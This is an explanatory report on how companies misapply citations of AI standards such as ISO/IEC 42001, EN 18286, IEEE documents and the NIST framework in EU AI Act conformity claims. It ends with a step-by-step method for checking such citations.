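# Detecting misapplied citations of technical standards in AI conformity claims

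## What it means to cite a standard in a conformity claim

A technical standard is a document, agreed in a standards body, that sets requirements, test methods or guidance. A conformity claim is any statement that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements, whether in a signed legal declaration or in one line on a website. Companies that sell AI systems cite standards to support such claims in tenders, on product pages and in the paperwork required by the European Union's AI Act. (The AI Act is a 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk and applies most of its duties to "high-risk" ones, such as tools that rank job applicants.) A citation is misapplied when the document, its legal status or the certificate behind it does not support what the company claims.

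A company can misapply a citation in good faith, by misidentifying the kind of document it cites or by assuming that the document has more legal weight than it does.

### Kinds of document

ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 30107-3 serve quite different purposes. A buyer could reasonably suppose that meeting one is much like meeting another, because all three come from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission.

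The simplest kind of standard, a requirements standard, states what a thing must do or contain. Standards writers mark requirements with the word "shall", so an assessor can check the thing against each "shall" sentence and decide whether it conforms. The European standards bodies are drafting several requirements standards for AI. One draft, listed in the catalogue of the standards shop iTeh Standards as *prEN 18229-1* (2026), deals with the logs an AI system keeps of its own operation.

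A management system standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, also consists of "shall" sentences, but it applies to an organisation. An auditor using ISO/IEC 42001 examines policies, responsibilities, risk procedures and records. The audit does not measure how often the company's model makes errors, so a company can hold a genuine certificate and still sell a system that performs badly.

Test methods describe how to measure something. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers tests of how well a biometric system resists spoofing, such as someone holding a printed photograph up to a face scanner. A laboratory that follows it produces error rates that others can compare. The standard sets no pass mark, so a reader can't tell from "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3" how well the system resisted spoofing.

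Guidance documents such as ISO/IEC 23894, on managing AI risk, give recommendations worded with "should". A company can report that it followed them, but it cannot strictly conform to them because they set no requirements. Voluntary frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), are looser still. NIST offers the framework as a set of outcomes that organisations may adopt in whole or in part, so "NIST-compliant AI" has no clear meaning.

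### Who vouches for what

In the simplest arrangement, a company declares its own conformity. Under the AI Act, the provider, meaning the firm that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, draws up and signs an EU declaration of conformity for each high-risk system. *Annex V*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the declaration to state that the provider issues it under its "sole responsibility". *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the current Act, shows that under Article 47 the provider takes responsibility for the system's compliance by drawing up the declaration. The provider must keep the declaration for ten years and give national authorities a copy on request.

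A firm that wants an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate hires a certification body, an outside organisation that issues certificates against a standard, usually not as part of any legal procedure. The certification body vouches only for what the standard covers, and only in the part of the firm that the certificate names.

A notified body does comparable work inside a legal procedure. An EU member state designates it to assess products under a particular law and notifies the Commission, hence the name. The Commission gives it an identification number and keeps a public list of these bodies and their permitted activities. Under the AI Act, a notified body assesses the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. Where necessary, the European Commission's *Annex VII* entitles it to full access to the training, validation and testing data. Its certificate therefore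 concerns a particular system and particular legal requirements. The certificate is valid for at most four years for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III), and at most five for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate.

Organisations that assess conformity must also be assessed themselves. Each EU country has a single national accreditation body, a non-profit public authority that accredits these organisations by confirming that they are competent for a stated scope of work. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by four employees of the German accreditation body, sets out which standards the assessors have to meet. Bodies that certify management systems must meet EN ISO/IEC 17021-1, and bodies that certify products must meet EN ISO/IEC 17065. Testing laboratories and inspection bodies have standards of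 their own.

The European association of accreditors recommends the product certification standard, ISO/IEC 17065, for notified bodies under the AI Act, because their work includes examining technical documentation as well as auditing a management system. Accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 audits shows that a certification body can audit management systems, but not that it can judge whether an AI product complies with the law.

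### How a citation gains legal force in the EU

None of this gives a standard legal status. The EU has a separate procedure for that, which dates back to 1985. Under that year's "New Approach", as the European Ombudsman describes it, EU legislation sets only "essential requirements" and leaves the technical details to European standards. The AI Act follows this pattern. Articles 9 to 15 require a high-risk system to have, among other things, risk management, data of suitable quality, logging, human oversight and an appropriate level of accuracy, but they do not give a figure for that level.

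The procedure starts with a request from the Commission to CEN and CENELEC, two of the three recognised European standards bodies. The Commission made its first request on AI in 2023 and replaced it two years later, after the Act's wording was final. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects. Eight concern AI systems, including risk management, datasets, robustness and cybersecurity. The other two are the provider's quality management and conformity assessment.

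JTC 21, a joint committee of the two bodies, drafts the standards. European Commission officials attend its meetings as observers but do not write the text, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. The drafters may build on ISO and IEC documents only where these fit the Act's definitions, objectives and requirements. The Commission asked for a new standard because it considers the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 not aligned with the quality management system that the Act requires.

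CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the publication of EN 18286 on 30 July 2026 as the first standard in support of the Act. It was then a finished European standard, written at the Commission's request, but it had no legal effect. The Commission still had to check whether the text satisfies the requirements it aims to cover. To help with this check, CEN and CENELEC must include in each standard a table, called Annex ZA, that describes which provisions the standard covers and how far. If the check succeeds, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates this step to 14 October 2026 for EN 18286. A provider that claimed a legal benefit from the standard in September was therefore wrong, although the same claim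 would have had a legal basis in November.

Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to harmonised standards whose references are in the Official Journal is presumed to meet the Act's requirements "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements". According to the European Commission, this presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof, so an authority that doubts the system has to disprove its conformity. Codes of practice, such as the one the Commission has endorsed for general-purpose AI models, do not provide this benefit.

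The presumption of conformity applies only to systems that conform to the standard, so a provider that cites a standard without meeting it does not get the presumption. The presumption is also limited to what the standard covers, so a standard on logging creates no presumption about accuracy. The Commission can also publish a reference with a restriction that excludes part of the standard from the presumption, even though the standard's title stays the same.

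EN 18286 fits the wording of Article 40(1) a little awkwardly. That article ties the presumption of conformity for high-risk systems to Section 2 of the Act's third chapter, which contains the requirements for the systems, but the duty to run a quality management system is in Article 17, which belongs to Section 3. A passage that legislators added to Article 40(2) in 2026 refers to a presumption for both sections, so EN 18286 probably does carry one for Article 17. Under either reading, it carries no presumption about the accuracy of an AI system.

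There is little else to cite for now. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service last updated on 21 October 2026, lists one harmonised standard and the rest as still in development. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. In the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, legislators acknowledge that the late standards made compliance more burdensome than expected. They postponed the high-risk rules, which now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027.

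### What a provider documents if it does not use the standards

A provider may ignore harmonised standards and interpret the legal text for itself, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* points out, but it then has more to document. The European Commission's *Annex IV* reproduces the Act's list of what the technical documentation must contain. Under point 7, the provider must list the harmonised standards it has applied in full or in part, if their references are published in the Official Journal. If it has applied none, it must describe in detail the solutions it uses to meet the requirements and list other relevant standards and specifications.

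ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework belong in that second list. They may be good evidence, but the provider still has to give the explanation they support.

Read literally, point 7 requires a provider to describe its solutions in detail only where it has applied no listed standard, so a provider that had applied a single one could name it and stop. The Act closes most of this gap elsewhere. The European Commission's *Article 17* requires the quality management system to state the means of ensuring compliance wherever the provider has not applied the relevant harmonised standards in full, or the standards do not cover all the relevant requirements. Because only one listed standard exists, this requirement applies to every provider.

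If standards are not delivered or are inadequate, the Commission may adopt common specifications, which are technical rules issued under its own authority. These carry the same presumption of conformity as standards but are less optional, because a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent.

### From standard to CE marking: an invented example

Suppose a firm in Antwerp sells a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants. Recruitment is an Annex III use, and the firm launches the tool in January 2028, after the rules for such uses have begun to apply. Suppose also, pessimistically, that EN 18286 is still the only standard with a reference in the Official Journal. The firm holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from an accredited certification body.

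Suppose a firm makes a tool that ranks job applicants. It builds its quality management system to EN 18286 and lists that standard in the technical documentation, but no listed standard covers the tool itself. The firm therefore describes its own solutions for making the CVs in the training data resemble those of future applicants, letting recruiters see the reasons for a ranking and overrule it, and ranking applicants with employment gaps accurately. It attaches its test reports and mentions ISO/IEC 42001 among the other standards it has used. Employment tools go through internal control, so the firm alone checks its quality management system and documentation against the Act, without a notified body.

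The firm's managing director then signs the declaration of conformity. The declaration names the tool and the firm and states that the tool conforms to the Act. Because CVs are personal data, it also states that the tool conforms to EU data protection law. It cites the harmonised standards used, including EN 18286. Annex V, which lists what the declaration must contain, has no entry for ISO/IEC 42001, and the firm leaves the entry for a notified body and its certificate blank.

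Finally, the firm adds the CE marking, which a provider uses to indicate that a system meets the requirements of the Act and of any other EU law that calls for the mark. Providers apply the mark themselves; nobody awards it. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency for the supervision of AI, calls it a "key indicator (but not a test)" of conformity in a guide for companies. Because the tool is software, the firm displays a digital mark in the interface. The mark has no identification number after it because no notified body carried out the assessment. If one had, its number would have to follow the mark and appear in any advertising that mentions the mark. The firm then registers the tool in the EU's database and begins to sell it.

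Everything is in order until someone in marketing writes, "CE-certified and ISO/IEC 42001-certified, independently proven fair under the EU AI Act." The mark and the certificate are both real, but the firm affixed the mark itself, the certification body audited the firm's processes, and no outsider has examined the ranking for fairness. A more careful colleague proposes "conforms to EN 18286 and is therefore presumed to comply with the AI Act". This is better but still wrong, because the presumption covers the quality management system at most.

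An employer comparing this tool with two others would have to know most of the distinctions above to notice either mistake. The first thing to establish is how often companies misapply citations in this way. The second is who can detect it, whether that is an independent assessor before the sale, an authority or a court after it, or almost nobody.

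## What the cited ISO, IEEE and NIST documents cover, and how claims exceed them

A standard's scope clause, usually a paragraph or two near the front, states what the document applies to, and it is the cheapest part to check a claim against. NSAI's *Information technology* (2026), the edition of ISO/IEC 42001 that Ireland's standards body sells, costs €82, but its sales page shows the scope clause for free. Searching by number works better than searching by title, because the titles of all four ISO/IEC documents below begin with "Information technology".

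| Document | Subject | Does it contain requirements? | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | An organisation's management system for AI | Yes, for the organisation | That a particular AI system works well or is lawful |
| ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | How organisations manage AI risk | No, only guidance | That anyone has found or reduced a given risk |
| ISO/IEC 42005:2025 | How organisations assess an AI system's effects on people and society | No, only guidance | That those effects are acceptable |
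| ISO/IEC 30107-3:2023 | Tests of how well biometric systems detect spoofing at the sensor | Yes, for testing and reporting | That the system passed, or that it resists attacks that bypass the sensor |
| IEEE 7000 series | Mostly processes for handling ethics, transparency and bias in AI systems | Mostly yes, but IEEE 7010 is a recommended practice | That the company's chosen values match what the law protects |
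| IEEE CertifAIEd | Criteria for certifying AI systems on accountability, transparency, bias and privacy | Yes | Compliance with the AI Act |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework and generative AI profile | Voluntary outcomes and suggested actions | No | Certification or compliance of any kind |
| NIST face recognition tests | Error rates of algorithms that developers submit | No, this is a test programme | The accuracy of a product as a customer installs it |

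### Management systems and guidance

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) applies to any organisation that "provides or uses products or services that utilize AI systems". Both a chatbot's developer and an accountancy firm that only uses the purchased chatbot are therefore eligible for a certificate.

The standard also leaves much to the organisation. It lists reference controls, such as recording where training data came from. The law firm DLA Piper's article *The role of harmonised standards as tools for AI act compliance* (2024) notes that organisations may choose among these controls or design their own. They record their choices in a "statement of applicability" and justify any omissions, so two companies with the same certificate may have quite different controls.

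A company can receive an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate before it has a product. According to *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* from the AIQI Consortium, an industry group concerned with AI quality, a new company may be able to obtain one before it is fully operational if it shows that suitable policies, procedures and governance are in place.

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology* (2023), gives organisations guidance on managing AI risk, which they can adapt to their own context. ISO/IEC 42005 gives similar guidance on impact assessments, which ISO/IEC 42001 requires and in which an organisation considers how a system could affect individuals and society. A company can follow all of this guidance and still wrongly conclude that its system harms nobody.

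In *AI Watch*, a report from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) found ISO/IEC 23894 useful but "light in terms of formal specification". An assessor would therefore have little to check. They also found that the standard deals with risks to the organisation and does not define procedures or metrics for testing an AI system.

### Spoofing tests, face recognition tests and the NIST framework

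ISO/IEC 30107-3 comes closer to measuring a product, because a laboratory presents fakes to the sensor and reports how often the system accepts a given type of fake and how often it rejects a real person. The scope clause covers only attacks at the sensor. It excludes software that feeds a fake video straight into the data stream, bypassing the camera.

The number and type of attacks tested also matter. If a laboratory tries 150 printed photographs and the system accepts none, the true acceptance rate could still be about 2 percent, because at that rate 150 independent attempts would all fail about one time in twenty. The test also gives no information about silicone masks if the laboratory did not try any.

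In NIST's face recognition tests, developers submit an algorithm as software, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have not seen. NIST publishes how often the algorithm fails to match two pictures of the same person and how often it wrongly matches pictures of different people.

Each NIST face recognition test result applies to one submitted version of an algorithm, one kind of photograph and one task. An algorithm that reliably compares a traveller with a passport photo may do worse when it searches a large police database, and the version a company submits may differ from the one it sells. NIST issues no certificate, so any claim of "NIST-certified face recognition" is false. The results can still show that a company has exaggerated its product's accuracy. In a 2024 case against IntelliVision, the US Federal Trade Commission compared the company's accuracy claims with NIST results.

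NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, groups desirable outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It involves no test by NIST. One outcome is that the organisation evaluates fairness and bias and documents the results. A company can achieve this outcome even if the results are very poor, because the framework lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. The generative AI profile of 2024 applies the same functions to twelve risks, such as confidently stated falsehoods, and suggests optional actions for each, which are often more concrete than the framework itself.

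### How much of the draft AI Act the IEEE documents covered

The Joint Research Centre's report is a rare attempt to quantify how far such documents cover the law. Soler Garrido and colleagues compared the draft AI Act with eight IEEE documents, of which five were standards and three were sets of CertifAIEd certification criteria. Two experts read each document separately, then agreed on a score for each relevant requirement. The score is roughly breadth multiplied by depth, and a score of 1 means the document covers the whole article in ideal detail.

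| Requirement in the draft Act | Highest score | Document with that score |
|---|---|---|
| Record-keeping | 0.75 | P7001, transparency of autonomous systems |
| Data and data governance | 0.60 | P7003, algorithmic bias |
| Risk management | 0.56 | IEEE 7000, ethical design, and P7003 |
| Human oversight | 0.56 | Accountability criteria |
| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 0.50 | P2841, deep learning evaluation |
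| Transparency and information for users | 0.38 | Transparency criteria |
| Quality management | 0.38 | Accountability criteria and bias criteria |

Only six of the 36 scores reach 0.5. A standard's title can be a poor guide to how it scores. P7001 is a transparency standard, yet it scored 0.22 on the Act's transparency article and 0.75 on record-keeping. The transparency article requires particular items in the instructions for use, whereas P7001 is mostly about explaining a system's behaviour.

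IEEE 7000 sets out a process for turning ethical values into design requirements, but the company picks the values, a limitation that a single score does not capture. Soler Garrido and colleagues observed that a company could apply the process successfully without addressing the risks the Act covers. The standard requires companies to prioritize legal requirements, which helps, but an assessor would still have to examine the company's choices.

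The reviewers found that many of the certification's transparency criteria relied on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", so the result could depend heavily on the assessor. IEEE has since added a fuller procedure for CertifAIEd, in which a harm-benefit analysis determines which sets of criteria apply to a product. This may make assessments more consistent, but it also means that two products with the same mark may have met different criteria.

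These scores are fairly rough. The reviewers advised readers not to rely on them alone, and left out requirements that a document addressed only slightly. They were looking for material that European standards writers could reuse, and they found plenty, especially on bias and logging. They also worked from a draft of the Act and, in several cases, from drafts of the standards. IEEE has since published final versions of P7001 and P7003, so nobody should quote the old scores for them. Still, a vendor who presents one of these documents as covering the Act needs better evidence than this comparison provides.

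For some claims, even full coverage by a standard might not be enough. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, argue that technical standards cannot certify compliance with fundamental rights, because violations depend too much on context and a court has to judge them. This argument is strong against a claim like "certified non-discriminatory" but much weaker against a claim that a system logs its inputs, which an engineer can check.

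### Why ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 on 18 December 2023, shortly after EU legislators reached political agreement on the AI Act. In January 2024 DLA Piper wrote that CEN and CENELEC were expected to adopt it, and that it would "therefore gain the status of a harmonised European standard". In one passage the firm added that the standard would first have to be published in the Official Journal. In its conclusion the firm omitted this condition and told organisations responsible for high-risk AI that the standard would help ensure they benefited from the presumption of conformity.

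This expectation had some basis. Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan in support of the AI Act*, had found that the international standards then under consideration already covered part of the Act's requirements. European standards bodies also often adopt international standards instead of writing their own.

By May 2024 the Commission had made its objections public. Slides from a webinar, the European Commission's *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), list four problems with ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 23894:

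- Their objectives and terms, including the definition of risk, differ from the Act's.
- They concentrate on organisations and have little to do with products.
- They contain much guidance and few requirements.
- They leave gaps in the technical subjects that the Act covers.

The definition of risk matters in practice. Under the Act, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The slides contrast this with a definition of risk as the effect of uncertainty on an expected result, which may be good or bad. Suppose a bank's credit model wrongly rejects a few hundred applicants a year. The bank loses a little business, but an applicant who loses a home purchase suffers serious harm. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 should alert the bank to such harm to individuals, but the bank's own objectives still shape the management system as a whole.

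The freedom to choose controls was probably a more basic obstacle. *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith's commentary on the draft European standard, explains that a harmonised standard may not leave arbitrary decisions to the provider, such as which controls to select from the list in ISO/IEC 42001. New definitions alone would not have solved this. If a company could leave out a control and still conform, an authority could hardly presume that the company had met the legal duty behind that control.

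Logging illustrates the gap between ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #10* (2024), a law firm's comparison, found that both call for automatic event logs. ISO/IEC 42001 lets the organisation decide at which stages of a system's life to keep logs, as long as they run while the system is in use. The Act requires logging capability throughout the system's lifetime, and the logs must help identify situations in which the system may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk. It also requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months, while ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum period. Some of the Act's duties, such as the declaration of conformity and the CE marking, have no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001.

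The Commission's Joint Research Centre identified some relevant clauses in ISO/IEC 42001 that new standards could refer to (*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, 2024), but the European committee wrote a separate quality management standard, EN 18286.

### Why European adoption did not change this

CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard on 13 March 2026, fulfilling the first half of DLA Piper's forecast. Shops now sell it as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026. CEN and CENELEC endorsed the text "without any modification", so every mismatch the Commission listed remains.

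The letters "EN" mean that the European standards bodies have adopted a document. Their national members must then adopt it as a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones. For EN ISO/IEC 42001, this duty applies in 34 countries, including Switzerland, Türkiye and the United Kingdom, where the AI Act is not national law.

A harmonised standard also needs a request from the Commission. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the draft of EN 18286, cites the Commission's request in its foreword and includes an Annex ZA that links the text to the Act. The foreword of EN ISO/IEC 42001 mentions no such request, and the standard has only Annexes A to D, with no Annex ZA. The Official Journal does not list EN ISO/IEC 42001 under the Act.

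CEN has adopted ISO/IEC 23894, a guidance document, as EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024. According to the Joint Research Centre, a document that contains only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity. The "EN" prefix alone therefore does not show that a standard provides this presumption. On its sales page for EN ISO/IEC 42001, NSAI tells buyers to check the EU's website for a citation in the Official Journal.

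The term "harmonized structure" in the introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 adds to the confusion. It refers to the common clause numbers and headings that ISO uses for all its management system standards, including this one, and has nothing to do with EU law.

### Six kinds of misapplied citation

A company can apply a certificate to the wrong object by using one issued for its organisation to describe a product. For example, a start-up might sell a chatbot that advises patients whether to see a doctor, and call the chatbot "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on its website. The auditor would have examined how the start-up manages AI, but would not have needed to check whether the chatbot recognises the symptoms of a stroke.

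A company can wrongly claim that a document carries a legal benefit. DLA Piper's conclusion from January 2024 is an example, although it was a forecast, and a company that copied it onto its website today would be making a false statement. Specialists can also make mistakes that lead to such claims. The AIQI Consortium describes JTC 21 as an informal name for SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee that wrote ISO/IEC 42001, but JTC 21 is the European committee that drafts standards for the EU AI Act. A reader who confused the two committees could easily conclude that ISO/IEC 42001 was one of those standards.

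Some companies cite a document that supports only part of a claim as if it supported the whole claim. For example, a bank's supplier might advertise face login as "tested to ISO/IEC 30107-3 and safe from deepfakes". The laboratory may well have played deepfake videos on a screen in front of the camera, but the claim also includes videos that an attacker feeds directly into the software, which the standard does not cover.

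Some claims misstate a document's status by citing a draft as if it were final, or guidance as if it set requirements. Abbreviations offer some help in checking this. IEEE puts a "P" before the number of an unfinished standard, "prEN" marks a European draft, and "TR" marks an ISO or IEC technical report, which contains no requirements. Catalogue entries can mislead, however. The iTeh Standards shop's entry for the European edition of ISO/IEC 23894 (2024) introduces the contents as "major technical topics and requirements", although the document is guidance. A supplier who relied on that entry might promise "full compliance with ISO/IEC 23894" in good faith.

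**Wrong certificate scope.** The certificate is genuine and concerns the right kind of thing, but it covers a different part of the organisation. The AIQI Consortium confirms that an organisation, for the purposes of ISO/IEC 42001, can be a single department. In an invented case, an insurer obtains a certificate for the team that runs its customer service chatbot. It then mentions the certificate in a brochure about the software that prices life insurance, which another team built. (Whether the auditor was accredited to issue the certificate is a separate question.)

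A citation can point to a superseded or non-existent document. The same iTeh entry refers to "ISO/IEC 23894:2024", but ISO and IEC published that document in 2023. Only the European edition is dated 2024, so without "EN" the reference matches no document. The harm is slight here because the texts are identical. It could be greater for ISO/IEC 42001. A Norwegian online shop lists a "historical draft" of that standard from ISO/IEC (2023) under the same number and year as the final edition, so a company that built its procedures on the draft would cite the correct number and year despite having used the wrong text.

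Some of these errors take more documentation to detect than others. A reader can often tell from a catalogue that a cited edition does not exist, but usually needs the certificate to detect an error about scope and may need the test report to detect overstated coverage.

### When "aligned with" is accurate

Many companies can fairly reply that they don't claim conformity, only that their system or governance is "aligned with" a document. That can be true, and for the NIST framework it is close to the only accurate wording. It can also be useful, because a buyer learns that the company has probably thought about risks under recognised headings and can answer questions about them.

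The work that goes into an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is also of some use under the AI Act. Freshfields called the standard a valuable starting point and thought that following it might in some cases be enough to meet an overlapping duty, but warned that authorities might disagree. The draft of EN 18286 has an annex that maps its contents to those of ISO/IEC 42001, and Smith reports that it also includes notes for organisations that have already adopted the older standard.

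BSI, the British standards body, is careful when it writes that EN 18286 "aligns with" ISO/IEC 42001. It then describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a framework for governing AI across an organisation, so readers can tell that the two documents are compatible but have different purposes.

NQA, a certification body, goes a little further, writing that the structure a company sets up under ISO/IEC 42001 "facilitates compliance with the oversight and transparency requirements of the law". This is defensible as a statement about management, because a company with clear responsibilities will find most legal duties easier. But the Act's oversight requirement concerns the system itself, including whether the person using it can understand its output, override it and stop the system, and a good management structure does not add those capabilities.

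The wording becomes misleading when it describes the product instead of the documents. "Our governance follows ISO/IEC 42001, which overlaps with parts of the AI Act" is accurate if the company follows the standard. Most buyers would take the similar-sounding "Our AI is aligned with the EU AI Act through ISO/IEC 42001" to mean that the product complies. The defence that the company never used the word "complies" is rather weak, since the sentence has little commercial value unless readers infer compliance.

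Vague claims are a problem even when nobody intends to mislead. Because "aligned" has no fixed threshold, a company that applied two of the NIST framework's outcomes can call its product "NIST-aligned", as can one that applied nearly all of them, and a critic would struggle to prove either wrong. The claim becomes informative when the company says what it did. A hypothetical supplier of exam-marking software might write: "We used the measurement part of NIST's 2023 framework to plan our tests for bias. Our own staff ran the tests in May 2026, and we have not yet tested essays by pupils with dyslexia." A school could act on that information, although it would look less impressive in a brochure than "NIST-aligned".

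## How to check a citation, step by step

"NIST-aligned" is too vague to check, but a claim that names a standard and a legal benefit is not. A buyer, a competitor or an official can test such a claim with six questions:

1. Does the document exist in the edition that the company cites?
2. Has the Official Journal published a reference to it under the law in question, and did the Commission attach a restriction?
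3. Does the scope clause include this kind of system and this kind of company?
4. Which provisions of the law does Annex ZA link to which clauses?
5. Did the company apply those clauses in full?
6. Does its evidence concern the version of the system now on sale?

The steps mostly run from easiest to hardest. Anyone with a browser can look up an edition or an Official Journal reference in a few minutes, but finding out whether a company applied a clause in full requires access to its files. A single "no" usually defeats the claim or at least narrows it. If the company claims no benefit under EU law, the questions about the Official Journal and Annex ZA don't apply.

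The worked example here is EN 18286:2026, the quality management standard, because it is the only standard so far with an Official Journal reference under the AI Act.

### Edition and legal status

A search for "18286:2026" finds both the final standard and a draft from October 2025, which the Slovenian standards institute issued in January 2026 as "oSIST prEN 18286:2026". The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), carries a warning on its cover that it "shall not be referred to as a European Standard", and its contents and annexes differ from those of the final text. The free sample on iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence*, the shop's page for the final standard, consists of pages from the draft, so a reader who relies on it will see the wrong table of contents.

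"BS EN 18286:2026" is a harmless variation of "EN 18286:2026". The text is the same, and BSI has only added its own prefix.

The standard had no legal effect until 14 October 2026. CEN and CENELEC had adopted it on 12 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, and were already calling it the first harmonised standard for the AI Act on 30 July. A checker should therefore ignore the word "harmonised" and look for the reference to the standard in Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. A reader may also see the date 19 October, when the Commission announced the citation, according to *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* on the Spanish engineers' portal Ingenieros.es.

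Older guides may point to the wrong part of the Official Journal, because the Commission used to list harmonised standards in the C series (information and notices) and now publishes the references in the L series (legislation). A shop catalogue is no substitute for the Official Journal, because it can link a standard to a law and to standardisation requests before the Commission has reviewed that standard. For example, the iTeh entry for EN 18286 links it to the AI Act and to two standardisation requests, M/593 and M/613, and explains what happens when the Official Journal cites a standard, but none of this proves that the Journal has cited EN 18286.

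A standard's listing can also change, so a brochure that was accurate in 2026 may no longer be accurate in 2029. The European Parliament or a member state may formally object to a listed standard, and the European Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

Checking the legal status may become more complicated under a proposal the Commission made in October 2026. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) describes it as a new regulation to replace the current one on European standardisation. *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that it would let companies use interim outputs of the standards process to support conformity and would widen the use of specifications from outside the European standards bodies. If legislators accept this, showing that a cited document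 is only a draft will no longer be enough to rebut a claim.

### Whether the standard fits the system and the company

StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry in an online catalogue of standards, has a free abstract that answers most of this question. EN 18286 is for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems, primarily those that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service.

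A hospital that buys a triage tool is a "deployer", the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system. It can't cite EN 18286 to support a claim about its own legal duties, even if its supplier can. CEN-CENELEC's announcement is a little misleading here because it describes the standard as a step towards showing compliance "when applying a high-risk AI system", which sounds like something a hospital does. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use is a provider, because the Act counts supply for own use as putting a system into service, so the standard fits.

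The word "primarily" means that others can use the standard too. The maker of a spam filter may follow EN 18286 and say so. But Article 17, which covers quality management, binds only providers of high-risk systems, so the company has no duty under it that an authority could presume it has met.

### What Table ZA.1 covers

Each row of the table in Annex ZA pairs a legal provision with the clauses that support it, and may add remarks that limit that support. In EN 18286, Table ZA.1 covers Article 17(1) and the first sentence of Article 11(1). Some rows apply only under conditions that a provider has to meet in addition to the clause.

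Article 17(1) lists what a quality management system must contain, including a strategy for regulatory compliance, procedures for testing and data management, a way of reporting serious incidents, and a division of responsibilities among staff. The first sentence of Article 11(1) only requires the provider to draw up the technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. The rest of Article 11(1), which requires the documentation to demonstrate compliance and contain the items in Annex IV, has no row. A provider that follows EN 18286 can therefore claim a presumption that it writes its documentation on time, but not that the content meets those requirements.

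The table also omits Article 17(2) to (4). This hardly matters for most providers, because paragraphs 3 and 4 only adjust the duty for companies, such as banks, that already run quality systems under other laws. Paragraph 2 could matter to a small firm, because under it the system should be proportionate to the provider's size while keeping the rigour that the Act requires. The introduction to the October 2025 draft has similar wording, but the final table does not cover this point. A ten-person start-up that simplifies its review procedures therefore has to show for itself that it has not simplified them too far.

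The missing row most likely to mislead people is the one for Article 9, on risk management. Article 17(1) requires the quality management system to include the risk management system that Article 9 describes, and the draft had a clause headed "Actions to address risks". In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC, a European consumer organisation, describes the standard as including measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. All of this is compatible with the table, because a quality management standard can require a company to have a risk procedure, assign people to it and keep records without covering the substance of Article 9, which requires the provider to identify the foreseeable risks of the particular system, reduce them, and be able to justify those that remain.

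A separate standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, deals with that. It was still a draft when CEN and CENELEC sent it to their members for comment in May 2026.

In the table, the drafters of a standard describe the coverage of their own text, so how far a reader can trust it depends heavily on the Commission's review. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, in reply to an inquiry, that its AI Office would do the review with help from the Joint Research Centre. The review checklist includes whether tests are reproducible and whether the standard merely repeats or interprets the law. In February 2025, about a dozen officials tried the checklist on all the AI drafts and found problems with the level of technical detail and with how the standards fitted together.

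The European Ombudsman reached much the same view in *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November on a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. She found no maladministration and concluded that the standards undergo meaningful review before approval. She also suggested ways to make the drafting more transparent. A checker who wonders why a row has a condition currently has little chance of finding out, because the Commission considers that it must refuse access to the drafters' preparatory papers to protect the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

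### Article 17 and the wording of Article 40(1)

Article 40(1) names only Section 2, and Article 17 is in Section 3, so a lawyer could object that a company gets no presumption of conformity with Article 17 even if it applies every clause of EN 18286. The wording of Article 40(1) is also a problem because its subject is high-risk AI systems "in conformity with harmonised standards", but companies, not systems, conform to a quality management standard.

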